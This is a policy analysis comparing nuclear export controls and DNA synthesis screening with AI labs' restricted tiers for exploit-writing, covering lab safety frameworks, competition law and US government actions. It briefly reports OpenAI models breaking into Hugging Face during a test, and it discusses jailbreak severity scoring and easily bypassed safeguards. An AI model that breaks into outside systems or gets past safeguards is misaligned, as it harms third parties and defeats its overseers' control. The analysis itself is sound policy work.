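- The buyer gets the same promises from anyone to whom it resells the goods, and needs the original seller's consent to resell the most sensitive ones.
- Sellers "exercise restraint" in supplying enrichment and reprocessing plants.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines call for restraint but would not have banned Germany's sale to Brazil. They are also non-binding, as the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* notes. Each government applies them through its own export licences.

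At first, nuclear suppliers did not have to tell one another about a sale in advance. They were to consult on sensitive cases when they thought it appropriate. If a supplier suspected that a buyer had broken its promises, they were all to consult promptly, and in the meantime none was to undermine another's measures against the buyer. They could then agree on a response, such as ending all nuclear sales to that country.

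The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not meet regularly between 1978 and 1991, according to its *What are the NSG Guidelines?*. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had bought much of the equipment for a weapons programme from companies in member countries. In 1992 the group added guidelines for dual-use goods, such as precision machine tools, and a stronger notification rule. A government that refuses an export licence now tells the other members, which are supposed to consult it before approving essentially the same sale. A buyer therefore can't quietly try one supplier after another. AI labs have no comparable public arrangement, so a security firm that Anthropic rejects can apply to OpenAI, which may never learn of the rejection.

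### Pakistan, the Khan network and India

France agreed in March 1976 to supply Pakistan with a reprocessing plant. The United States pressed both countries to drop the deal, and evidence grew that Pakistan wanted plutonium for a bomb. France proposed changing the design so that the plant would not produce pure plutonium, but Pakistan refused. France stopped work in 1978, when Pakistan already had most of the plans.

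France's withdrawal is the best evidence that competing suppliers can restrain one another. In December 1976 France had announced that it would sign no more contracts to export reprocessing plants, and West Germany made a similar announcement six months later. Each could then refuse a customer with less fear that the other would take the order. Both kept selling reactors. However, American pressure probably mattered more than the guidelines, which allowed such sales. Suppliers also found it easier to give up future sales than contracts they had already signed. Germany withstood American pressure over Brazil and kept the agreement, which DW reported was still in force fifty years later. The Wilson Center's *West Germany's Secret Nuclear Assistance to Iran* describes a very similar agreement that Germany signed with Iran in July 1976, but the Iranian revolution ended that cooperation before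 Germany had delivered any sensitive plants.

Pakistan instead got its bomb material by enriching uranium in centrifuges, which spin it as a gas. A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, had taken home centrifuge designs after working for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, a European enrichment company, and Pakistan bought many of the parts from European companies. From the late 1980s, Khan and a network of businessmen sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. The network collapsed after American and European authorities seized a shipment of parts bound for Libya in October 2003.

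The Khan network, a supplier outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, sold to customers whom the group's members would have refused. But Khan needed a theft and about a decade of work before he had anything to sell, and Libya never got a working enrichment plant from him. The limits therefore delayed the spread of enrichment plants by years, though Iran and North Korea eventually built them with his help.

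In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group weakened its rules by exempting India. The United States wanted to sell reactors to India and have it as a strategic partner, but India had nuclear weapons, had not signed the NPT and would not open all its sites to inspectors. The group makes decisions by consensus, so any member could have blocked the exemption. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand objected but gave way in September after heavy American lobbying. The exemption also allowed French and Russian companies to sell to India, and no American company has completed a reactor there since. China, which had joined the group in 2004, later supplied Pakistan with two more reactors, claiming that an agreement from before it joined covered them. That claim is disputed.

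This looks like a small loosening of the limits, started by the country that had founded the group to prevent a repeat of India's 1974 test. It did not spread to the most dangerous technology, enrichment and reprocessing. The group tightened its rules on those in 2011, requiring buyers to belong to the NPT, among other conditions. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that India and Pakistan have applied to join the group and failed because they are outside the treaty. AI labs have loosened their restrictions in a similar order. Anthropic, for example, let the public use its models to search for vulnerabilities but kept exploit-writing restricted.

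### How DNA providers screen orders

Biologists often order custom DNA sequences from companies. The service speeds up work on vaccines and gene therapies, but someone could also use it to obtain parts of a dangerous virus. In 2006 a reporter for The Guardian ordered a segment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London flat.

Many providers therefore screen orders using software that compares the requested sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. Gammack, who runs a DNA company, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that if the software finds a worrying match, the provider investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. AI labs similarly combine classifiers with vetting, but a DNA provider can look into an order for days before shipping it, while a classifier has to decide almost instantly.

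Five competing companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common protocol. The protocol's first requirement is to screen the complete sequence of every gene a customer orders, according to Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. Members also check customers, keep records, refuse and report suspicious orders, and follow export laws. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) counted 23 members and reported that a company must demonstrate its screening to join, but that the consortium does not require it to pass another test later.

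The consortium's founders said they made 80% of all synthetic genes, GEN reported, and IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* later gave roughly the same share for the enlarged consortium. That share measures output, but an attacker needs very little DNA, so the number of companies that would sell it matters more. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) counts about 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, and 23 members would be about 12% of them. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) also includes makers of shorter pieces and reports more than 700 known providers, only a small fraction of which have screening that outsiders can identify. Others may screen without advertising it.

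### The cost of screening, and how well it works

Checking customers costs more than comparing sequences, which free software can do. In a study that IFP cites, a human reviewer's check cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so the human check would add 7% to 20% to the cost of a new customer's first order, and the AI-assisted check would add about 1% to 2%. Regular customers cost less to screen because the provider doesn't have to repeat the full check for every order.

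Screening can also delay orders, and a provider that skips it may win the business, as Gammack complains. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) argues that a voluntary system favours companies that avoid the "modest cost of screening". Screening mostly benefits the public, and without good records investigators might never trace misused DNA to the company that made it. IFP adds that many providers see little risk because no one is known to have built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA.

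Providers have done poorly in tests of their screening. In the best-known test, by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 36 of 38 providers shipped material that the researchers thought they should have stopped. IFP notes that experts hotly debated the methodology of such published studies, but says that unpublished studies, including one its writers worked on, also found screening across the industry inadequate. Some of the companies that failed had declared that they screened. The consortium has therefore been better at getting competitors to adopt a common standard than at making sure it works.

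IFP disputes the idea that one careless DNA provider makes everyone else's screening useless. If providers that screen catch 90% of dangerous orders and an attacker picks a provider at random, the attacker's first order has an 82% chance of succeeding when 20% of providers screen and a 28% chance when 80% do. A failed attempt may also bring the police. In IFP's model, screening does little good until more than half of providers do it, and IFP proposes a target of 80%.

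This works only if attackers can't tell which companies screen. Otherwise they go to one that doesn't, and the chance of success is 100% in both cases. IFP therefore opposes publishing lists of companies that screen, even though such lists would bring responsible companies more customers.

### Is DNA screening mandatory anywhere?

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the terms. Suppliers must verify customers, report suspicious orders and screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the screening software and the suppliers. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal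 funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy exempts privately funded buyers, so a supplier that serves only them doesn't have to screen. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Critics quoted in 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a Chinese report on coverage in *Science*, doubted that NIST would have enough money for the work and pointed out that the policy doesn't cover DNA-printing machines already in laboratories.

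California has gone further with a law, signed on 30 September 2026, that requires screening by every company that makes DNA in the state or sells it there, whoever funds the customer. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026), sets fines of up to $5,000 a day. The law specifies no start date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, with some requirements following in October. But it ties companies to the 2024 federal framework, which the November policy replaced, and lets them attest to their own compliance. Self-attestation was a weakness of that framework, since some companies that attested to screening did it badly.

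Other governments are further behind:

- The British government published voluntary guidance in 2024. In August 2026 ministers were considering a law, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*.
- The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect the EU to adopt it in 2027.
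- China has no national screening policy, Mehta and Hopkins write, although large Chinese providers such as BGI belong to the consortium.

As of early December 2026, no country appears to have a law in force that requires every DNA synthesis provider to screen orders, and California is about to become the first large market with one. Two bills in the US Congress could extend the requirement nationwide.

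A large buyer can influence suppliers abroad without a treaty. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. A German provider told IFP that it adopted better screening because its customers wanted to stay eligible for American research grants. The effect is weaker on companies without such customers. About 34% of providers are Chinese, and ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* warns that buyers could avoid an American rule by ordering from countries with laxer rules.

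Many DNA companies want governments to make screening compulsory so that companies that screen aren't at a disadvantage to those that don't. Large companies may also hope that regulation will burden smaller competitors, a risk that Mehta and Hopkins acknowledge. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The letter was easy for them to sign because DNA companies would bear nearly all the cost.

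### How AI labs compare

Five features help explain why nuclear suppliers restrained themselves better than DNA providers did. The ratings in the table are rough judgements of whether each feature is good, mixed or poor for keeping a restriction in place.

| Feature | Nuclear exports | DNA synthesis | AI labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of suppliers | Good: 7 governments at first, 15 by 1977 | Poor: about 200 for genes, over 700 in all | Mixed: a few frontier labs, with open-weight developers months behind |
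| Cost of entry | Good: billions, and usually a government's help | Poor: within reach of small companies | Mixed: enormous at the frontier, much lower for followers |
| Visibility of a breach | Mixed: plants are conspicuous, parts are not | Poor: only a test reveals bad screening | Mixed: opening is obvious, loosening is not |
| Backing by governments | Good: export licences and American pressure | Mixed: voluntary until recently | Mixed: some official involvement, but labs largely decide |
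| Revenue lost by refusing a sale | Poor: potentially a DM 12 billion contract | Mixed: few refusals, but checks raise costs | Good: probably a small share of sales |

For the newest capabilities, the AI market resembles the nuclear one, but within half a year it starts to resemble the DNA market, with more suppliers, some of which barely check their customers. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are known to have large vetting programmes, fewer than the seven governments that first met in London. But nuclear suppliers had much longer before an outsider could compete with them. Khan's network made its first sales to Iran about nine years after the IAEA published the guidelines, while GLM-5.3 took less than five months to come close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

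When a lab opens a restricted tier, attackers can see it as easily as competitors can. A criminal who wants an exploit can try several models in an afternoon, usually at little risk, and use whichever one provides it. Labs therefore can't count on the uncertainty that makes partial DNA screening worthwhile.

Government backing is harder to rate. In nuclear trade, companies needed an export licence to sell a reprocessing plant, so the United States could negotiate with a handful of governments. A French company, for example, needed permission to sell one to Pakistan. The US government showed in June that it can halt an AI model, and it reviews applicants for Anthropic's most permissive access level. But companies don't need its permission to sell the public AI models that write exploits.

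The labs' main advantage is that they lose little business by refusing. Brazil would not have bought American reactors without the enrichment technology, so American companies lost the whole order, whereas most of Anthropic's customers never ask for an exploit. Security companies may take all their business elsewhere, as Brazil did, but a lab can vet them and sell them the restricted model, an option American reactor companies lacked in 1975.

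## Can labs bind themselves, or one another, to keep a tier restricted?

Nuclear suppliers agreed on common conditions of sale, which each government applied through its own licences. AI labs have each written their own rules. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the model evaluation group METR, lists twelve developers with such policies. Several of the leading labs have rules that take competitors' behaviour into account, so a lab that wanted to open its restricted tier might be able to do so without breaking them.

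### What the labs' own rules allow

OpenAI has the most explicit clause. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical, and requires safeguards at each. A restricted tier can be one of these safeguards, because OpenAI may argue that a model is safe to release on the grounds that only trustworthy people can reach it. If a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires for that capability. It must first confirm rigorously that the release has happened, and then meet three conditions:

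- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the competitor's and shares information to back this up.

If two labs had the same clause, the third condition would keep them from undercutting each other, since each would have to stay stricter than the other. The condition constrains a lab much less when its competitor has hardly any safeguards. The safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 were easy to bypass in Anthropic's tests, so a lab could weaken its own a great deal and still be stricter than Z.ai.

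The first condition is looser than it sounds. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. A rise in ordinary ransomware attacks would probably not count.

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation first, but OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and can decide without it. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI published it.

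Competitors can also influence OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When the advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create. OpenAI doesn't have to announce anything at this step, so a competitor's release could lower OpenAI's standards without the public knowing. However, the framework covers significant changes to how OpenAI offers an existing model, so giving everyone the model behind Daybreak Red would require a new review, even though OpenAI would not have trained anything new.

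Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, and to delaying a model if it could not. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and promises to follow them only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. According to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, the old promise to pause no longer applies if Anthropic believes it isn't ahead of its competitors. In April, the company added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate (Anthropic 2026, log of changes).

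The revised policy protects Anthropic's biology restrictions much better than its hacking restrictions. Anthropic plans to keep its biology classifiers and its access controls for trusted biology users at least as strong as they are now, regardless of what others do. That comes close to a promise to keep the biology tier closed. But the policy's list of dangerous capabilities covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, not hacking, and neither of the two updates Anthropic made by the end of May added it. So Anthropic could apparently let the public use Mythos to write exploits without breaking its main safety policy.

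Anthropic itself judges whether its competitors are doing enough. Outsiders can review its published risk reports. Under a change made in April, the trust that elects four of Anthropic's seven directors can request such a review and must approve the reviewers.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* gives a similar reason for caution about acting alone, stating that some of the company's protections would reduce the risk to society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". This is an argument for weakening a protection after a competitor's release, but unlike OpenAI's clause, it doesn't set conditions for doing so. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version, found that Google still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

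Meta's February 2025 framework made a model's risk rating depend partly on what competitors offered. A model reached the most serious level if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. A model can hardly do that if a competitor already sells the same help, so a competitor's release could lower the rating of Meta's model without Meta invoking any special clause. In August 2025, xAI instead set numerical limits, such as answering fewer than one in 20 of the dangerous requests in its tests. Competitors' releases don't change those limits, although xAI can rewrite them.

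It is less clear who decides at these two companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide.

### Does restraint by one lab reduce the danger?

Anthropic defends its conditional promises by pointing to the total risk from all developers. It argues that if a careful lab paused while others continued, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

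But every lab can make this argument about the others. Suppose two labs have both opened their hacking functions, and nine in ten of the attackers whom either lab turned away would use the other. Each lab can correctly calculate that closing its own tier would prevent only 10% of the attacks its customers carry out, so both could honestly decide to stay open. Yet if both closed, they would prevent all the attacks that depend on their models.

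Critics of Anthropic's change were at least as concerned about trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI newsletter writer Zvi listed a promise not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous among the commitments Anthropic had abandoned. He also reported the view of Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, that the specific commitments had been a mistake from the start and that aspirational goals work better. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive" and argued that Anthropic could have written the condition into the original policy if it had always intended one. A competitor deciding whether to keep its own tier closed has to consider whether Anthropic will later add conditions to any promise it makes now.

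Anthropic's defence applies better to pausing than to keeping a tier restricted. A lab that stops training falls behind in everything it sells, whereas one that withholds exploit-writing still has a leading model, nearly all of its customers and the money to do safety research, so it has little reason to fear becoming irrelevant. The remaining argument, that attackers will go elsewhere, becomes true only once someone else offers the capability. OpenAI's clause handles this better because it requires a confirmed release, not just a belief that competitors are careless.

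### What happened when OpenAI's rules applied to Astra

OpenAI's rules had their first serious test in August 2026, when the company was preparing GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking.

In this case, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Another passage requires only sufficient safeguards during development. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model got this far, but had not done so.

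OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that failed to meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and encryption of the model's parameters. This satisfied the stricter instruction if the new requirements amounted to a Critical standard, and it was up to OpenAI to decide whether they did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the framework as requiring safeguards for internal use and does not mention a halt.

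| Date | OpenAI | Competitors |
|---|---|---|
| July | Its models break into Hugging Face during a test, and it then pauses some training for two weeks | Anthropic restores Fable 5 to general sale |
| 7 August | Cannot rule out that Astra is Critical, and pauses some work on it | |
| 14 August | | Anthropic reports that it need not pause, and Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 |
| 18 August | Still has its largest planned training run on hold | |
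| 28 August | Restarts that run | |
| 3 September | Releases Astra | Anthropic, Google and Meta update their models in the same week |

Astra reached the market 27 days after the first announcement. The framework caused only part of the delay. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini (2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*) that the release was late by "a certain number of weeks" because of the pause after the Hugging Face break-in, and that the company then took extra time to make the launch safe. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also attributes the two-week training pause to the break-in. Without the break-in, the framework might have produced a shorter delay.

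OpenAI has not published what the delay cost, but its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to "great cost and delays" to its research. The paper estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored, and this expense continues after the delay. If a model earns most of its money in its first six months, as Anthropic's do, a 27-day delay equals about 15% of that period. But a late release postpones the period without shortening it, unless a competitor ends it by releasing something better on a date that OpenAI can't change. OpenAI also had GPT-5.6 Sol and its Daybreak models to sell in the meantime.

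Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety organisation Fathom, argued that the delay also kept more of OpenAI's researchers from leaving, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Several senior safety staff had already left.

Astra is decent evidence that a lab will accept a delay to follow its own rules, even when its main competitor has just announced that it sees no need to stop. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that researchers could not continue their work until it met the requirements, however long that took (in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). But OpenAI never had to choose between its rules and its market position. Patience (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, pointed out that Astra, when it came out, beat Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in most of the comparisons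 OpenAI published. A four-month delay that left OpenAI in third place would have been a much harder test. Freedman expected how long such efforts last to depend partly on market pressure.

A lab's safety policy binds it only loosely, because the lab can edit it. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February, and OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its own, "now that models are approaching or reaching" the policy's thresholds, as Axios put it in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI describes its changes as a tightening, and the measures it has announced do add safeguards. Still, neither company has yet applied a rule about its most dangerous category of model exactly as written years earlier.

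Nothing suggests that OpenAI has used its clause on competitors' releases, and it would have to acknowledge publicly if it did. At the end of August, the release of GLM-5.3 might have given OpenAI an excuse to loosen access to hacking skills that GLM-5.3 already had, but not to Astra's most advanced hacking functions, which OpenAI kept for a small group of testers.

### What have the labs agreed with one another?

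The Frontier Model Forum is the main body for cooperation between labs. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. Its members work on common methods for testing models, and in 2025 they agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Sharing this information could reduce the risk that a lab opens a tier because it has underestimated the danger. But the forum has no known rule requiring members to keep a capability restricted.

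The scale for rating jailbreaks, which Anthropic drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, is more specific. As Anthropic explains, each jailbreak gets a score on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it work for?
- How easily can someone turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can someone find out about it?

The sum determines a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The developer can raise the result if the formula underestimates the danger, but cannot lower it. For the worst jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are using against power grids, Anthropic proposes to begin countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. OpenAI is also working with industry partners on a common rating.

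The scale doesn't require labs to restrict anything, and it becomes more lenient when a competitor opens its tier. If a jailbreak gives an attacker no more than existing tools do, it rates 0 regardless of its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every scanner detects it. Similarly, if one lab sold exploit-writing to everyone, a jailbreak that extracted equally good exploits from any other lab's model would drop towards 0. This is a reasonable way to measure added danger, but it means labs cannot use the scale to hold one another to a fixed standard.

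A lab that rated jailbreaks of its own models too leniently would be hard to catch. Outsiders would need to know the jailbreak technique to check the score, and publishing the technique would help attackers. A trusted evaluator could test the technique privately on every lab's models and publish only the scores.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had separately found, while testing unreleased models, mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, and both withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. They also moved up their own switch to newer encryption standards to the first half of 2027.

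This is the closest the two companies have come to coordinated restriction, but they restricted knowledge rather than a product. Neither had customers waiting to buy the attack, and both depend on the cryptography in question, so neither had much reason to break the arrangement. A breach would be obvious if one of them published the method, but very hard to detect if an employee leaked it to a government. The companies will face a harder decision when they want to sell the models that found the weaknesses. They would then have to stop customers from using the models to find the same weaknesses, and the announcement does not settle how. Two labs also made such discoveries independently, which suggests that a third could, and that lab would not be part of the arrangement.

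### Why a promise between labs could be illegal

If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to sell exploit-writing only to vetted users, they might be breaking competition law, which exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell.

In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge others under the "rule of reason", asking whether the agreement harms competition more than it helps. A pact among labs to keep a tier restricted would limit output and exclude a class of customers, but a court might still apply the rule of reason because the arrangement is unfamiliar and excluded customers could gain access by passing a check.

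Even then, the labs could not rely on their best argument, which is that competition would endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a rule that forbade engineers to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to do cheap, careless work and make buildings and bridges dangerous. The court rejected this defence without deciding whether the society was right about the danger. It held that defendants cannot justify an agreement under the rule of reason by assuming that "competition itself is unreasonable". It added that making exceptions to the Sherman Act for "potentially dangerous goods and services" would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute", since so many products can cause serious harm if made badly.

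The labs would make the same kind of argument, that competition for customers would push them into selling a dangerous service to people who should not have it. The benefits of restricting access would also go largely to people whose gains do not count for legal purposes. A hospital that escapes a ransomware attack is better off whether or not it buys AI models, so its safety is not a benefit to competition among the companies that sell them.

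Some agreements about safety would be easier to defend. The court left open the possibility that professional rules could be lawful if they help a market work, and labs could design a common vetting standard to do that. If every lab accepted the same check, a penetration tester could pass it once and choose among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which would increase competition for that customer. Each lab would still have to decide for itself whether to require the check.

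Labs can also each continue to restrict a tier without agreeing to do so. Competitors can legally make the same decision this way, even while watching one another closely, but public statements can make it unclear whether they have agreed. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, whose chief executive had proposed ending a price war with its only rival on a conference call with analysts. A lab that publicly offered to keep its tier closed as long as OpenAI did the same might attract a similar complaint. The existing clauses in the labs' policies concern safeguards, not prices, and no regulator is known to have objected to them.

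Coordinating through an intermediary doesn't remove the antitrust risk. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes several ways for labs to stop work when a test reveals a dangerous capability. In one, the labs agree among themselves to pause. In another, a single auditor tests all their models, and each lab agrees to pause if any model fails. An auditor would make breaches much easier to see, but US courts can treat separate contracts with one middleman as a single conspiracy if each company signed because it expected the others to. Apple lost a case on roughly this basis after arranging e-book prices with five publishers.

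It would be odd for the US government to prosecute labs for cooperating on security, since it has been encouraging them to do so. Private lawsuits are a bigger worry. A security firm that lost business because three labs had jointly excluded it could sue for three times its losses, even if officials approved of the agreement.

### European law is more open to a safety argument

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit production or technical development. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. But an agreement is exempt if it meets four conditions. It must improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, impose only indispensable restrictions, and leave some competition in place.

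An agreement to withhold a product has passed this test before. In a decision published in 2000, the European Commission allowed the makers of nearly all the washing machines sold in Europe to stop making and importing the least efficient ones. It calculated that the benefit to society from reduced pollution was more than seven times the extra amount buyers would pay for the machines. Buyers would also recover that extra cost through lower electricity bills.

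AI labs could argue along the same lines, because most companies that buy AI models are also potential victims of hacking and would share the benefit. The labs would also still compete on everything except the withheld functions. They would find it harder to meet the requirement that the restriction be indispensable, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already restrict exploit-writing without any agreement. The longer they keep doing so, the harder it becomes to prove that they need one. Their case would be strongest just after one of them had opened its tier, but an agreement would also be hardest to reach then.

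An agreement can also break the law by making companies less careful. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because German carmakers had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Labs would run the same risk if they agreed on how much to block and the agreement discouraged any of them from blocking more, so agreeing on a minimum is safer than agreeing on a fixed level.

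### Exemptions

Congress does not appear to have passed an exemption for AI labs that want to jointly restrict access to their models, though some existing laws and policies cover parts of what they might want to do.

The Defense Production Act seems to offer the most promising legal route to an agreement between labs. It lets the US government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors when it finds a threat to national defence, which includes threats to critical infrastructure. Companies that keep to such an agreement have a defence against competition claims, including private lawsuits. Officials must supervise the meetings, and the Attorney General must find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic. A pact to keep AI that can write exploits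 away from people who might attack power grids seems to fit the law's purpose, but labs can't start the process without the government.

Other protections are narrower. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the damages that registered research ventures and standards bodies can face, but it excludes most agreements about what the members sell. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. That statement should cover much of the work on rating jailbreaks. Labs could also ask the Justice Department to review a planned agreement. A favourable reply would show that the department did not intend to sue, but it would not stop anyone else from suing.

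In 1990 Congress gave television companies a three-year exemption from competition law so that they could agree on guidelines for reducing violence in their programmes. The exemption did not require them to agree on anything, and it did not cover agreements that led to a boycott. The networks published joint standards in 1992. A similar law could let AI labs set common terms for vetting and restricted functions for a few years, with an end date that would make Congress review the results. The ban on boycotts would need careful wording, because a restricted tier is meant to keep unvetted customers out.

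A lab can reduce the temptation to open first without an agreement with its competitors. It could publicly promise to announce 60 days ahead that it will open a restricted capability, to give defenders time to prepare. Competitors with an equally capable model could then open theirs on the same day, so the first lab would gain few customers by moving first. The notice might instead start a rush to open, and a lab under enough pressure could withdraw the promise. But everyone would see a lab break the promise, which isn't true of most of the labs' current commitments.

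Labs may also lobby together for a binding rule. US courts generally protect competitors from antitrust liability when they jointly petition the government, even for a law that would restrict competition. Labs that could not safely agree among themselves to restrict exploit-writing can therefore campaign together for a law that requires the restriction.

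## Can governments hold the restriction in place?

A law could require every lab to keep exploit-writing in a restricted tier, which the labs can't safely agree to do themselves. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a lab gained 3 a quarter by opening while its competitor restricted. If the penalty for breaking the law were larger than that gain, each lab would do better by restricting, regardless of what its competitor did.

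To deter a lab from opening access, the penalty has to exceed what the lab could earn by doing so. On the earlier assumptions, opening access would bring Anthropic about $170 million to $850 million a quarter, so a fine of a few million dollars would not deter the company, but the threat of taking a model off the market might. The US government took a model off the market in June 2026, but the public version it stopped already had its hacking functions blocked.

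### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May. He postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects" of it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, an investor and his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The signed order gave the government 30 days to review a new model, down from 90 in the original proposal, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

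The text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary procedure within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of a classified test of hacking ability. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and choose those partners together with officials.

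The order therefore gave the government a role in running restricted tiers, but it did not require any lab to have one. It also stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security, a legal publication, argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a statute.

The order also addressed the complaint that small defenders are left out. It directed the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

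### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later the government used a different power, this time a compulsory one. On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an export-control directive ordering it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind.

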